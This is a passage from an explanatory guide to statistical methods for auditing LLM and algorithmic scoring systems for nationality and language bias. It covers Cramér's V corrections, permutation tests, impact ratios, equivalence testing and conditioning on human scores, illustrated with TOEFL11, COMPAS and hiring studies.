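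The problem is worse in larger tables. The earlier audit with forty nationalities, five bands and 1,200 applicants has 39 × 4 = 156 degrees of freedom. A perfectly even-handed system would typically get a V of about 0.18 there too, which is above the medium cut-off of 0.15 for five bands.

Chance also inflates V when the association is real. A random sample of 300 essays from TOEFL11 would have a χ² of about 57, with 20 from chance and 37 from real differences between languages. V would be about 0.31 instead of 0.25. An auditor who compared a small pilot with a full-scale audit could easily conclude that the association had weakened when only the sample size had changed.

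Bergsma (2013), in *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s*, proposed a correction. It subtracts the amount that chance adds to χ²/n on average, and slightly reduces the number of rows and columns used in the scaling:

a = max( 0, χ²/n − (r − 1)(c − 1)/(n − 1) )

r′ = r − (r − 1)²/(n − 1)

c′ = c − (c − 1)²/(n − 1)

corrected V = √( a / (min(r′, c′) − 1) )

For all of TOEFL11, χ²/n is 0.1229. Subtracting 20 / 12,099 = 0.0017 leaves a = 0.1212. The corrected number of columns is 2.9997 instead of 3, so the corrected V is √(0.1212 / 1.9997) = 0.246. With 12,100 essays, the correction is hardly worth making.

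The correction matters a lot with 300 essays. The amount to subtract is 20 / 299 = 0.0669, and the column count is adjusted from 3 to 2.987. If χ² is 57, then χ²/n is 0.19, a is 0.19 − 0.0669 = 0.1231, and the corrected V is √(0.1231 / 1.987) = 0.25. If first language has no connection with grades and χ² is a typical 20, a is 0.

| | χ² | Ordinary V | Corrected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12,100 essays | 1,487 | 0.248 | 0.246 |
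| 300 essays, same association | 57 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 300 essays, no association | 20 | 0.18 | 0 |

In Bergsma's simulations, the corrected version did better than the ordinary one in tables larger than 2 × 2, especially when the table was large and the sample was small. The two performed about equally well in 2 × 2 tables.

The correction removes the average effect of chance, but chance still affects individual samples. With 300 essays and no association, the corrected V is above 0 almost half the time and 0.14 or more in one sample in twenty, so the auditor still needs a significance test. The auditor should also report which version of V they used, or a later auditor may compare a corrected figure with an uncorrected one.

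### Shuffling and resampling

The ordinary χ² test is unreliable with those 300 essays. Each language would have about 27 essays, with only three expected in the low band. All eleven low-band cells, a third of the table, would therefore have expected counts below five, which breaks Cochran's rule.

A permutation test avoids the problem. The auditor randomly shuffles the first languages among the scored essays, which breaks any connection between language and score, and then calculates V. Doing this 9,999 times gives a good estimate of the values of V that chance produces in a sample of exactly this size and make-up.

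If 40 of the shuffled values are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (40 + 1) / (9,999 + 1) = 0.0041. Adding one to both numbers counts the real list as one of the possible arrangements. The average of the shuffled values shows how much of the ordinary V would be expected from chance alone.

Shuffling keeps the number of essays per language and per band fixed, so it is closely related to the exact test that uses a random sample of possible tables. Le Jeune and colleagues chose that test because many of their samples were too small for the ordinary test, and it proved more robust in simulated data.

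When applicants submit several statements each, the auditor should run the permutation test by shuffling origins between applicants, keeping each applicant's statements together. Otherwise the test gives a wrong answer, because an applicant's scores are likely to be similar. Three statements from each of 400 applicants carry less information than 1,200 statements from separate people would. The same applies when the auditor scores each statement several times. If all the repeats were identical, V would stay the same but χ² would be multiplied by the number of repeats, so a gap could look significant just because the auditor ran the model more often. *GEMCo* widens its confidence intervals for a similar reason, since passages from the same conversation tend to resemble each other.

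Auditors usually estimate the precision of V with the bootstrap, because the permutation test doesn't measure it. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the real one, putting each essay back after drawing it, so some essays repeat and others are left out. Since TOEFL11 has a fixed 1,100 essays per language, the auditor should draw within each language. After a few thousand rounds, each producing a value of V, the middle 95% of the values form an interval. For the full TOEFL11 table, it runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.26.

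With 300 essays, the simple version of this method gives an interval that is much too high. In the example above, the sample has a V of 0.31 and the population's true V is 0.25. Resampling adds chance variation to a table that already contains some, which raises χ² by about 20 a second time. The resampled values centre on about 0.36, and the interval runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.43, which excludes the true value.

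One repair is to measure how far each end of the interval is from the sample's V, then put each distance on the opposite side of V. The upper end was 0.12 above 0.31, so the new lower end is 0.12 below it, at 0.19. The lower end was 0.03 below, so the new upper end is 0.03 above it, at 0.34. The new interval contains 0.25, and its width shows that 300 essays can establish little about eleven languages.

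Another problem with the unflipped interval is that it will almost always lie above 0, even when the scoring system treats every group alike, because V can't be negative and is practically never exactly 0 in a table of this size. An auditor therefore can't use the interval to establish that an association exists, and needs the permutation test for that.

### Adding the true outcomes to the table

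So far the table has contained only origin and score. Gursoy and Kakadiaris's equal confusion test (2022) uses a table with a column for each pairing of predicted and true outcome. A yes-or-no prediction gives four columns: correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly cleared and wrongly cleared. If a model and human raters both sort essays into three bands, there are nine. The measure of unfairness is the Cramér's V of this wider table.

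Researchers calculated Cramér's V for COMPAS, American software that predicts reoffending, using its predictions of violent crime for 4,020 people from Broward County, Florida. V was 0.12 by sex, 0.13 by race and 0.16 for the two combined. The researchers rated all three as small but statistically significant.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris's own breakdown shows that a small V can hide large differences between groups. Among people with no new charge for a violent crime within two years, COMPAS had flagged 31% of the African-American defendants and 15% of the white defendants. It had wrongly flagged 468 African-Americans, compared with the 363 expected if there were no association, which gives an adjusted residual of +8.5. The groups of 26 Asian and 7 Native American defendants were too small for their results to reach significance, as Gursoy and Kakadiaris had warned.

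The test has a serious drawback for an origin audit, because it is also affected by real differences between groups. In the earlier example, 100 of the 200 applicants in group A were strong, and 60 of the 200 in group B. A model that classified every applicant correctly would accept 100 and reject 100 in A, and accept 60 and reject 140 in B, which gives a V of 0.20.

In that example, the model that satisfied separation also gets exactly 0.20. In both cases, the association comes entirely from the different numbers of strong applicants. Gursoy and Kakadiaris acknowledge that their standard is strict, since it demands independence, separation and sufficiency at once.

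*Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (2024) more usefully calculates V separately for each true outcome. Strong and weak applicants go in separate tables, each comparing group with predicted score. Both models in the example get a V of 0 in both tables, as they should. For TOEFL11, the auditor would make a table of first language against the model's band for each of the three bands that human raters assigned. Any association that remains in those tables can't come from the uneven grades in the original table, unless the bands are so broad that essays within them still differ in quality.

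## What a low Cramér's V can hide

Cramér's V can be close to 0 even when a scoring system treats one group much worse than another. The reason is easiest to see with two groups and a single pass mark, where the formula simplifies to:

V = |p₁ − p₂| × √(w(1 − w)) / √(p(1 − p))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' pass rates, p is the overall pass rate, and w is one group's share of the applicants. V therefore depends on the gap in pass rates, the overall pass rate, and how evenly the applicants divide between the groups.

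### Rare selection and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 1,000 domestic and 1,000 foreign applicants compete for a scholarship, and an LLM scoring system shortlists 5% of the domestic applicants and 2.5% of the foreign ones. V is 0.025 × 0.5 / 0.19 = 0.07, below Cohen's cut-off for a small effect, although domestic applicants are twice as likely to be shortlisted. With rates of 50% and 25%, also a two-to-one ratio, V would be 0.26. If the system shortlisted 5% of domestic applicants and no foreign ones, V would be only 0.16.

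The impact ratio catches this. It is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, here 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. American guidelines on employee selection from 1978, which Hurlin and colleagues quote, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. (The agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the EEOC, is close to withdrawing them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but anyone can still use the calculation.)

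A low ratio could also be a matter of luck. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. For significance, they divide the gap by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The selection rates are s₁ and s₂, the group sizes are n₁ and n₂, and a shortlist fails this test if z reaches 1.96. In the scholarship example, z = 0.025 / 0.0085 = 2.9, so the shortlist fails both tests.

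The impact ratio can also hide a disparity, because it depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a system passes 98% of domestic applicants and 80% of foreign ones, the ratio is 0.82 and the system satisfies the four-fifths rule. But it rejects 2% of domestic applicants and 20% of foreign ones, so foreign applicants are ten times as likely to be rejected. With groups of equal size, V is 0.29. When nearly everyone passes, the auditor should also calculate the ratio of rejection rates.

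### Groups that make up a small share of applicants

Suppose 9,900 domestic applicants pass at 30% and 100 foreign applicants pass at 10%. The impact ratio is 0.33, but V is only 0.04. With the same pass rates and 5,000 people in each group, V would be 0.25. Rejecting all 100 foreign applicants would raise V only to 0.07, because they make up just 1% of the applicants.

This matters more for nationality than for most traits, because a typical applicant pool has a few large nationalities and many small ones, and V mostly reflects the large ones. The auditor should list every group's pass rate next to V, with an interval for each. If 10 of a group's 100 applicants pass, a standard 95% interval runs from about 5% to 17%. The whole interval is well below the domestic rate of 30%, so 100 people are enough to establish a gap this large.

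The usual approximations are unreliable for a group of ten people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing, which uses large-sample formulas for big groups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones. A Bayesian estimate starts from a range of plausible pass rates and narrows it as results come in. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start and one applicant out of ten passes, the 95% interval for the pass rate is 2% to 41%. The auditor can't tell whether the country's applicants do worse than domestic ones, and should say so in the audit instead of leaving the country out.

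### Direction and order

V doesn't show which group scored higher. It also treats score bands as unordered labels, so shuffling the columns of a contingency table doesn't change it. Here are three invented scoring systems, each applied to 100 domestic applicants and 100 from abroad. For the average, low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

| System | Domestic: low, medium, high | From abroad: low, medium, high | V | Average band: domestic, from abroad |
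|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 20, 20 | 20, 40, 40 | 0.41 | 1.6, 2.2 |
| B | 20, 20, 60 | 40, 40, 20 | 0.41 | 2.4, 1.8 |
| C | 20, 60, 20 | 40, 20, 40 | 0.41 | 2.0, 2.0 |

System A favours applicants from abroad and system B favours domestic ones. System C gives the two groups the same average but puts more applicants from abroad in both the high and low bands. This helps applicants from abroad if the university admits only the high band, but hurts them if it rejects only the low band.

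The difference in mean scores is the simplest measure that shows which group scores lower. It also uses the original scores, so it detects changes within a band, which V misses. If a system took two points off every foreign applicant who deserved 14, they would all stay in a 12–14 band and V wouldn't change, but the group's mean would fall. However, a mean counts every point equally, even though losing a point just above the pass mark can make an applicant lose a place, while losing one far below it doesn't affect the outcome.

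A rank test needs only the order of the scores, and it can detect a steady shift that the chi-squared test misses. The Mann–Whitney test ranks everyone from both groups together, gives people with equal scores the same rank, and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. (The Kruskal–Wallis test does the same for three or more groups.) Suppose the counts in five score bands, from lowest to highest, are 30, 38, 40, 44 and 48 for 200 domestic applicants, and 48, 44, 40, 38 and 30 for 200 applicants from abroad. V is 0.15, and the chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The rank test gives 0.003. The chi-squared test allows for any pattern of differences across the five bands, so it needs more people to detect a steady shift.

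The size of the shift can also be measured ordinally, by how often a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. In the TOEFL11 table of human grades, a random essay by a German speaker is in a higher band than one by a Japanese speaker 59% of the time, in a lower band 7% of the time, and in the same band the rest of the time.

### Gaps that cancel when jobs are pooled

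Suppose a company uses one LLM scoring system for warehouse and finance jobs, and 500 domestic and 500 foreign applicants apply for each type of job. The system passes 40% of domestic and 60% of foreign applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 60% of domestic and 40% of foreign applicants for the finance jobs. For each type of job, V is 0.20 and the impact ratio is 0.67. In the combined table, both groups pass at 50%, so V is 0 and the impact ratio is 1.

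Something similar happened with real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, screened between 2018 and 2022 by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model (not an LLM) to tell the employer's current staff from other players, then used it to decide whether to recommend each applicant.

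Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold, and given the number of applicants in each group, V would be about 0.05. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions individually, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of this. In management jobs, for example, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, although 14.7% of the individual positions showed adverse impact.

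Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a plain account of the study, reports the researchers' estimate that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have gone forward if the tool had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most-favoured group. The true number may be higher, because about 60% of applicants didn't state their race and the researchers tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who did. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they could show that the gaps existed but not whether they were justified.

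Pooling jobs can also create a gap. For example, a system might pass 60% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, with no difference by origin within either job. If 80% of domestic applicants but 20% of foreign ones apply for the easier job, the combined pass rates are 52% and 28%, and V is 0.24.

An auditor who wants one overall test can calculate χ² for each job and add the results. Opposite gaps can't cancel, because χ² is never negative. In the warehouse and finance example, each job contributes 40, and the total of 80 is far more than chance would plausibly produce. The test that Hurlin and colleagues propose for credit scores handles different classes of borrower in this way. The same approach works for a university that scores essays on several topics or uses a different scoring guide for each department.

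### Combined identities

Gaps can also cancel out when groups are combined. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the system passes 60% of domestic women, 40% of domestic men, 40% of foreign women and 60% of foreign men. Domestic and foreign applicants both pass at 50%, and so do men and women. V is 0 for both nationality and gender, but a table with one row per group has a V of 0.20.

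Listing every combination finds the gap, but it doesn't establish whether the combination itself matters. Suppose domestic men pass at 60%, and being foreign and being a woman each lower the rate by 10 points. If foreign women face only these two separate biases, they should pass at 40%. If they pass at 25%, there is also an interaction, an extra 15-point penalty beyond those two biases. Removing the two separate biases would close the gap in the first case but leave foreign women 15 points behind in the second.

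Many audits of LLMs blur this distinction, according to Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) in *LLM GerryMandering*. These audits report a combination of traits as a special problem if it fares worse than each trait alone, but two ordinary biases added together are enough to produce that result. To test how often this method misleads, the researchers built 150 datasets from real model answers, keeping the effect of each trait and removing all interactions. The method falsely flagged at least one pair of traits in every dataset, and an average of 66 out of 738.

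Rahul and colleagues' own method first fits a model in which the separate effects of each trait add up. It then measures how far each pair's average answers are from the model's prediction. To estimate how large these distances would be by chance, it keeps the predictions, randomly flips the signs of the residuals, and repeats the calculation 2,000 times. It flags a pair only if its standardised distance is larger than the largest distance across all pairs in 95% of those runs. This gave 0.09 false flags per dataset. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of known size, the method found 84% of them.

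The researchers then asked 13 open models to rate the personality and mental health of 10,000 fictional Indians, who differed in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. On average, 3% of the pairs had an interaction. The largest in every model involved gender identity and sexual orientation. Caste showed little interaction at first, because many caste combinations had few people. When the researchers changed only caste and class in otherwise identical descriptions, an interaction appeared in 12 of the 13 models. An auditor could also miss interactions involving nationalities that have few people in the data.

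The models in the study attributed traits to people but didn't select anyone, so 3% isn't an estimate of how often interactions occur in admissions or hiring. Only about half of the flagged pairs were flagged again with a new set of invented people. The effects could also be small. A typical model rated a queer transgender person's anxiety 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate effects of being queer and being transgender predicted.

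Grouping scores into bands can create the appearance of an interaction. The method's false alarm rate rose to 20% of datasets when the researchers rounded answers to four or five categories, and a pass mark can have a similar effect. Suppose domestic men's scores average 15 with a standard deviation of 3, the pass mark is 12, and the system takes off two points for being foreign and two for being a woman. There is no interaction in the scores. But if they follow a bell curve, about 84% of domestic men pass, 63% of domestic women and of foreign men, and 37% of foreign women. Adding the separate drops in pass rate for women and for foreigners would predict 42% for foreign women. The auditor should check the original scores before concluding that the system treats foreign women differently from what the two penalties imply.

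### When a test finds no difference

An audit of 200 domestic and 200 foreign applicants finds pass rates of 50% and 44%. V is 0.06, the impact ratio is 0.88 and the p-value is 0.23, so none of these figures would cause concern. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +16 points, so the system might slightly favour foreign applicants or put them as much as 16 points behind.

A non-significant result is not evidence of fairness, as Huang and Hooker (2026) argue in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. A company could pass an ordinary significance test just by keeping the sample small. With a very large sample, the test will flag gaps too small to matter. Huang and Hooker tested whether rating factors were standing in for race at 34 Illinois car insurers, an audit they present as an illustration because it used postcode-level data. The evidence was statistically significant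 for all 34 companies, but the effect exceeded their threshold for a substantial effect in only 16.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim of fairness. The auditor sets a margin in advance, say five percentage points, and starts by assuming that the true gap is at least that large in one direction or the other. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a gap of five points or more against foreign applicants, and the other checks the same for domestic applicants. The system passes only if both tests succeed.

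With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin, as *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end. Huang and Hooker allow for three verdicts, so that a sample too small to settle the matter counts as neither a pass nor a fail. With a five-point margin, they could work out like this:

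| Pass rates | People in each group | Significant difference? | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 48% | 5,000 | Yes | 0.4 to 3.6 | Pass |
| 50%, 40% | 2,000 | Yes | 7.4 to 12.6 | Fail |
| 50%, 44% | 200 | No | −2.2 to 14.2 | Insufficient information |

The first system has a statistically significant gap but still passes the audit, because the data rule out a gap of five points. If two groups have the same true pass rate of 47%, an auditor needs about 1,700 people in each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap that large.

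The margin has to suit the selection rate. In the scholarship shortlist, the rates are 5% and 2.5%, and the 90% interval for the difference is about 1.1 to 3.9 points. The shortlist would pass with a five-point margin, although foreign applicants are half as likely to be selected. When selection is rare, the auditor should set the margin on the ratio of the two rates, for example from 0.8 to 1.25.

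How strict the test should be also depends on how the result will be used. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes between certifying a violation, where a false accusation is harmful, and screening for early signs of one, where missing a problem is worse. To certify a violation, the auditor needs the lower confidence bound for the gap to be above the tolerated level. The audit with 200 people per group falls far short of that, but its observed gap of six points would be a good reason to collect more data.

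### Testing many groups at once

Suppose eleven nationalities with 100 applicants each all have a true pass rate of 30%. By chance, the highest observed rate will typically be about 37% and the lowest about 23%. The impact ratio is then 0.61 and z is about 2.2, so a fair system would typically fail both halves of the adverse-impact test. This happens because the auditor picked the two most extreme groups out of eleven and tested them as if they were the only two.

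Eleven groups make 55 pairs, so with the Bonferroni correction each pair would need a p-value below 0.05 / 55, or about 0.0009. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it also misses many real gaps.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, usually to 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The auditor then flags the last p-value at or below its limit and all the smaller ones. Suppose ten nationalities, each compared with domestic applicants, give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030 and five above 0.2. The first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure flags four nationalities. Bonferroni would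 flag one, and testing without correction would flag five.

The choice of correction made a large difference in the hiring study. Without a correction, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 6.1% against Hispanic applicants. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues used for their main results, the figures were 10.6% and 0.8%. They add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

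Equivalence tests have the reverse problem. If a fair system has an 80% chance of passing for each nationality, and the results are independent, its chance of passing for all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether an LLM can stand in for human annotators, also warns about requiring a pass in every group. The auditor can recruit more people, or report a verdict for each nationality and accept that some will be "insufficient information".

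### Choosing the measures

An audit needs several of these measures, because each misses something that another can detect. None of them accounts for real differences in the quality of the groups' work.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér's V | Any difference in the mix of score bands | Direction and order; large gaps when selection is rare or a group is small |
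| Impact ratio | Large relative gaps, even when selection is rare | Unequal rejection when most people pass; differences away from the pass mark |
| Gap in pass rates, with an interval | Direction, size and uncertainty | How serious a small gap is when few people pass |
| Difference in mean scores | Direction, and shifts within a band | Groups with the same mean but a different spread |
| Rank test | A steady shift up or down the scale | Differences in spread; the size of the shift in points |
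| Separate tables for each job or task | Gaps that cancel in pooled data | Gaps in jobs with few applicants |
| Table of combined identities | Gaps that cancel across traits | Whether a gap is more than two separate biases added together |
| Test against an additive model | Interactions between traits | Biases tied to a single trait |
| Equivalence test | Evidence that a gap is within the margin | Any firm verdict when the sample is small |

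## Telling biased scoring from real differences between groups

If applicants from abroad get lower scores, their work may be weaker on average, or the scoring system may be marking them down. To separate these explanations, the auditor compares the system's scores for people from different groups whose work received the same reference score from human graders.

### Comparing work with the same reference score

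Suppose trained graders and a model both score 600 domestic applicants and 600 from abroad:

| Human score | Domestic: people, model's average | From abroad: people, model's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100, 2.2 | 300, 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 200, 3.0 | 200, 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 300, 3.8 | 100, 3.6 | 0.2 |
| All | 600, 3.27 | 600, 2.53 | 0.73 |

The overall gap is 0.73 points, but it is only 0.2 among applicants with the same human score. The rest is there because the human graders also gave applicants from abroad lower scores.

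Stratification means sorting people by reference score and comparing groups at each level. If the outcome is pass or fail, the Mantel–Haenszel test combines the levels into one significance test. Test developers use it to find exam questions that are unusually hard for one group, as Johnson and McCaffrey (2023) explain in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*.

Regression helps when some levels have few people. The auditor fits S = a + bH + cG, where S is the model's score, H is the human score, and G is 1 for applicants from abroad and 0 for domestic ones. In the example, b is 0.8 and c, the gap at equal human score, is −0.2. The formula assumes the same gap at every level, but the auditor should still look at each level separately because scoring quality can vary a lot between them. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026),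 for instance, found that errors were concentrated in middling answers.

A third method is to analyse the model's error, S − H. Comparing only each group's average error can badly understate a bias. In the example, the average error is −0.07 for domestic applicants and −0.13 for those from abroad. The difference is 0.07, about a third of the gap at equal human score. The model pulls scores towards the middle, which raises the average for the group with more low scores and offsets most of the penalty. Adding H to the regression for the error corrects this and gives −0.2 again.

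*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs' scoring errors on essays by Asian and non-Asian learners of English. For most LLMs, the errors were similar on most types of essay, with differences of up to 5% on two types. But the analysis didn't hold the human score constant, so it could have missed a penalty if one group's essays were better.

Comparing average errors can also find bias where there is none. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, built an artificial scorer from human scores on a spoken English test plus random noise. It had no information about first language, but relative to the human scores, it put German speakers 0.13 standard deviations too low and Japanese speakers 0.11 too high. Predictions from noisy data drift towards the average, which lowers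 high scores, and German speakers had the most high scores. When every language group had the same mix of human scores, the differences fell below 0.02.

On a real speech scorer, which was not an LLM, the two methods gave differences in opposite directions. Compared with Spanish speakers, German speakers did 0.11 points worse on average error but 0.16 points better at equal human score. Japanese speakers did 0.33 points worse than Spanish speakers at equal human score.

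The same problem may affect a 2024 experiment by the testing organisation ETS, described in The Hechinger Report. GPT-4o graded 13,121 American school essays and scored them lower than human graders did, by about 1.1 points for Asian American students and about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. But Asian American students also had the highest human scores, and GPT-4o gave only three essays the top score of 6, while human graders gave it to 732. Almost never giving a 6 lowers the average score most for the group that earns the most 6s. Comparing students with the same human score would show whether the larger gap for Asian American students has another cause.

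### The same gap in every band of TOEFL essays

Gayed compared essays with the same human grade in TOEFL11, where grades differ widely by first language. The scorer was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, fine-tuned on 480 other TOEFL essays and their human scores. It scored each of the 12,100 essays from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, and Gayed converted these scores to the low, medium and high bands that the human grades use. The model's band matched the human one for 78% of the essays and was off by two bands for only two essays.

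Within each human-graded band, Gayed then tested whether accuracy depended on first language. Cramér's V was 0.20 in the low band, 0.20 in the medium band and 0.22 in the high band. Cohen's labels would call all three small, but some of the differences behind them are large:

| First language | All essays | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 20.0% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| French | 75.9% | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.3% |
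| Korean | 79.2% | 74.0% | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 63.9% | 91.9% | 51.6% |
| All eleven languages | 77.8% | 57.6% | 84.9% | 73.0% |

(The German figure for the low band rests on only 15 essays.)

The model scored Japanese writers lower than German ones throughout, but its overall accuracy was slightly higher for Japanese writers, so an auditor relying on that measure might conclude that it treated them slightly better. Low-band essays can only be misjudged upward, so scoring a group lower makes the model look more accurate in that band. It has the opposite effect in the high band, where essays can only be scored too low. Medium-band essays can be misjudged in either direction, but the model scored 721 of them too high and only 268 too low, so a group that it scored lower would again tend to have fewer errors. This is why accuracy for Japanese writers was the highest of all eleven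 languages in the medium band and the lowest in the high band.

Gayed compared writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish with those whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The European group scored higher in every band, by 0.21 points among low essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones. The order of the eleven languages was nearly the same in every band. The gap matters most near a boundary between bands. Of the essays that human raters considered low, the model moved 52% of the European group's into a higher band, but only 34% of the East Asian group's.

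The number of training essays per language doesn't seem to explain the gap. Korean and Spanish had almost the same number, 56 and 52, but the model scored Korean writers below the average for their band and Spanish writers above it. Chinese had the most, 83, and Chinese writers also scored below average.

### Better essays, or a different kind of English?

Gayed leaves open two explanations, which could both be true. The European essays may have been better within each band, since a medium essay could have a human score anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 and the public data include only the band. Or the model may have responded to features of the writing that vary with first language but don't count under the scoring guide, such as how an argument is organised.

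A rough calculation suggests that the width of the bands doesn't fully explain the gap. Suppose each language's true scores follow a bell curve that matches its shares of low, medium and high essays. The European essays would then be about 0.1 points better in the medium band and 0.2 in the high band, with almost no difference in the low band. That could account for much of the gap in the high band, but not in the other two.

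Random error in the human grades would add to these differences. Suppose German writers average 4, Japanese writers average 3, and one essay from each group gets a 3. The German essay is more likely to have been graded too low. If 80% of the variation in grades within each group reflects true quality, the best estimate of quality is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2 for the German essay and 3.0 for the Japanese one. A model that measured quality perfectly would therefore score German essays 0.2 higher on average than Japanese essays with the same human grade, and an auditor could mistake that gap for bias.

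The order of the languages fits this explanation. The languages that Gayed's model favoured most within bands are nearly the same ones that had the most essays in the human raters' high band (rank correlation 0.96). The speech scorer that Loukina and colleagues tested also favoured German speakers and marked down Japanese speakers, and in that study too, German speakers had the highest average human scores and Japanese speakers the lowest. Real differences that the human grades missed would produce this pattern, but so would a model that gives too much weight to features common in weaker English.

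*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how LLMs grade non-native phrasing in student answers when the content is equally correct. Two models took 1.35 and 0.90 points off essays for it, despite instructions designed to prevent such bias, but showed little bias in mathematics and programming. Whether the essay penalty is unfair depends on the scoring guide. Awkward phrasing is supposed to count against the writer in a test of English like the TOEFL, but probably not in a grant competition.

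Gayed suggests two kinds of data that could decide between the explanations: the raw human scores, which are not in the public collection, or an independent second rating of some of the essays. Raw scores would solve the problem of wide bands but would still contain random grading errors. New ratings on the full scale would address both problems, because the new graders' errors would be unrelated to those of the original graders.

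For example, new graders could score 200 medium-band essays from each region without knowing the writers' first languages. If they also score the European essays 0.33 points higher, the model's gap reflects quality as human graders see it. If they find no difference, the model is responding to something else. If the new scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the estimated gap would be accurate to within about 0.12 points, which is enough to distinguish a 0.33-point gap from no gap.

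### When the model recognises a non-native writer

*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) examines whether scoring errors are larger when a model can identify a writer's language background. The study used about 5,600 essays by American school students, 10% of them non-native speakers of English. GPT-4o, since superseded, judged whether each writer was a native speaker and, in a separate session, scored the essay from 1 to 6.

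When GPT-4o gave a definite answer about language background, it was right 82% of the time on average across six topics, while always answering "native" would have been right about 92% of the time. GPT-4o did better than that strategy only on distance learning, the one topic with many non-native writers, where it was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "native".

The researchers then split the essays by whether GPT-4o had correctly identified the writer's language background. Where it had, language background explained 9.3% of the variation in scoring error beyond what the human score explained, and errors were on average 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native writers. In the other essays, language background had no significant effect on scoring error after controlling for the human score. These figures don't show whether GPT-4o scored non-native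 writers too high or too low.

The study can't establish that GPT-4o recognised non-native writers and then treated them differently. Dividing the essays by whether the model guessed the writer's background correctly also divides them by their English. The correct group contains non-native writers whose English looks non-native and native writers whose English looks native, while the remaining essays include non-native writers who pass for native and native writers who don't. A model that reacted only to awkward phrasing, without forming any view of the writer, could produce the same result.

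### When the human scores are biased

All these comparisons rely on the human scores being correct. Suppose a domestic and a foreign applicant both deserve 14 points, but the graders give the foreign applicant 13 because of foreign phrasing. A model that copies this penalty matches the graders' scores and passes the audit, while a model that gives both applicants 14 appears to favour the foreign applicant by a point.

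There is some evidence of such penalties in a preliminary study cited by *Style over Substance?* (2026), in which reviewers gave the same scientific content lower ratings when its English looked non-native. The study covered only abstracts. Human graders may also miss differences in the text that affect a model's ratings. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), native Japanese speakers marked down emails by learners of every language background about equally, while the LLMs' ratings varied by background in line with real differences in the text. An auditor comparing emails with equal human scores could mistake that variation for bias in the models.

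Plasencia-Calaña (2025), in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, tried to predict human essay scores from demographic information alone. Agreement between predicted and actual scores, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.003 for essays on phones and driving but 0.81 for essays on seeking multiple opinions. GPT-4o-mini, which read the essays, reached only 0.25 to 0.33 on the latter topic. An auditor who finds agreement as high as 0.81 should examine the human scores before using them to judge a model. Such agreement doesn't prove that the graders were biased, because the groups who wrote on that topic may have differed greatly in skill.

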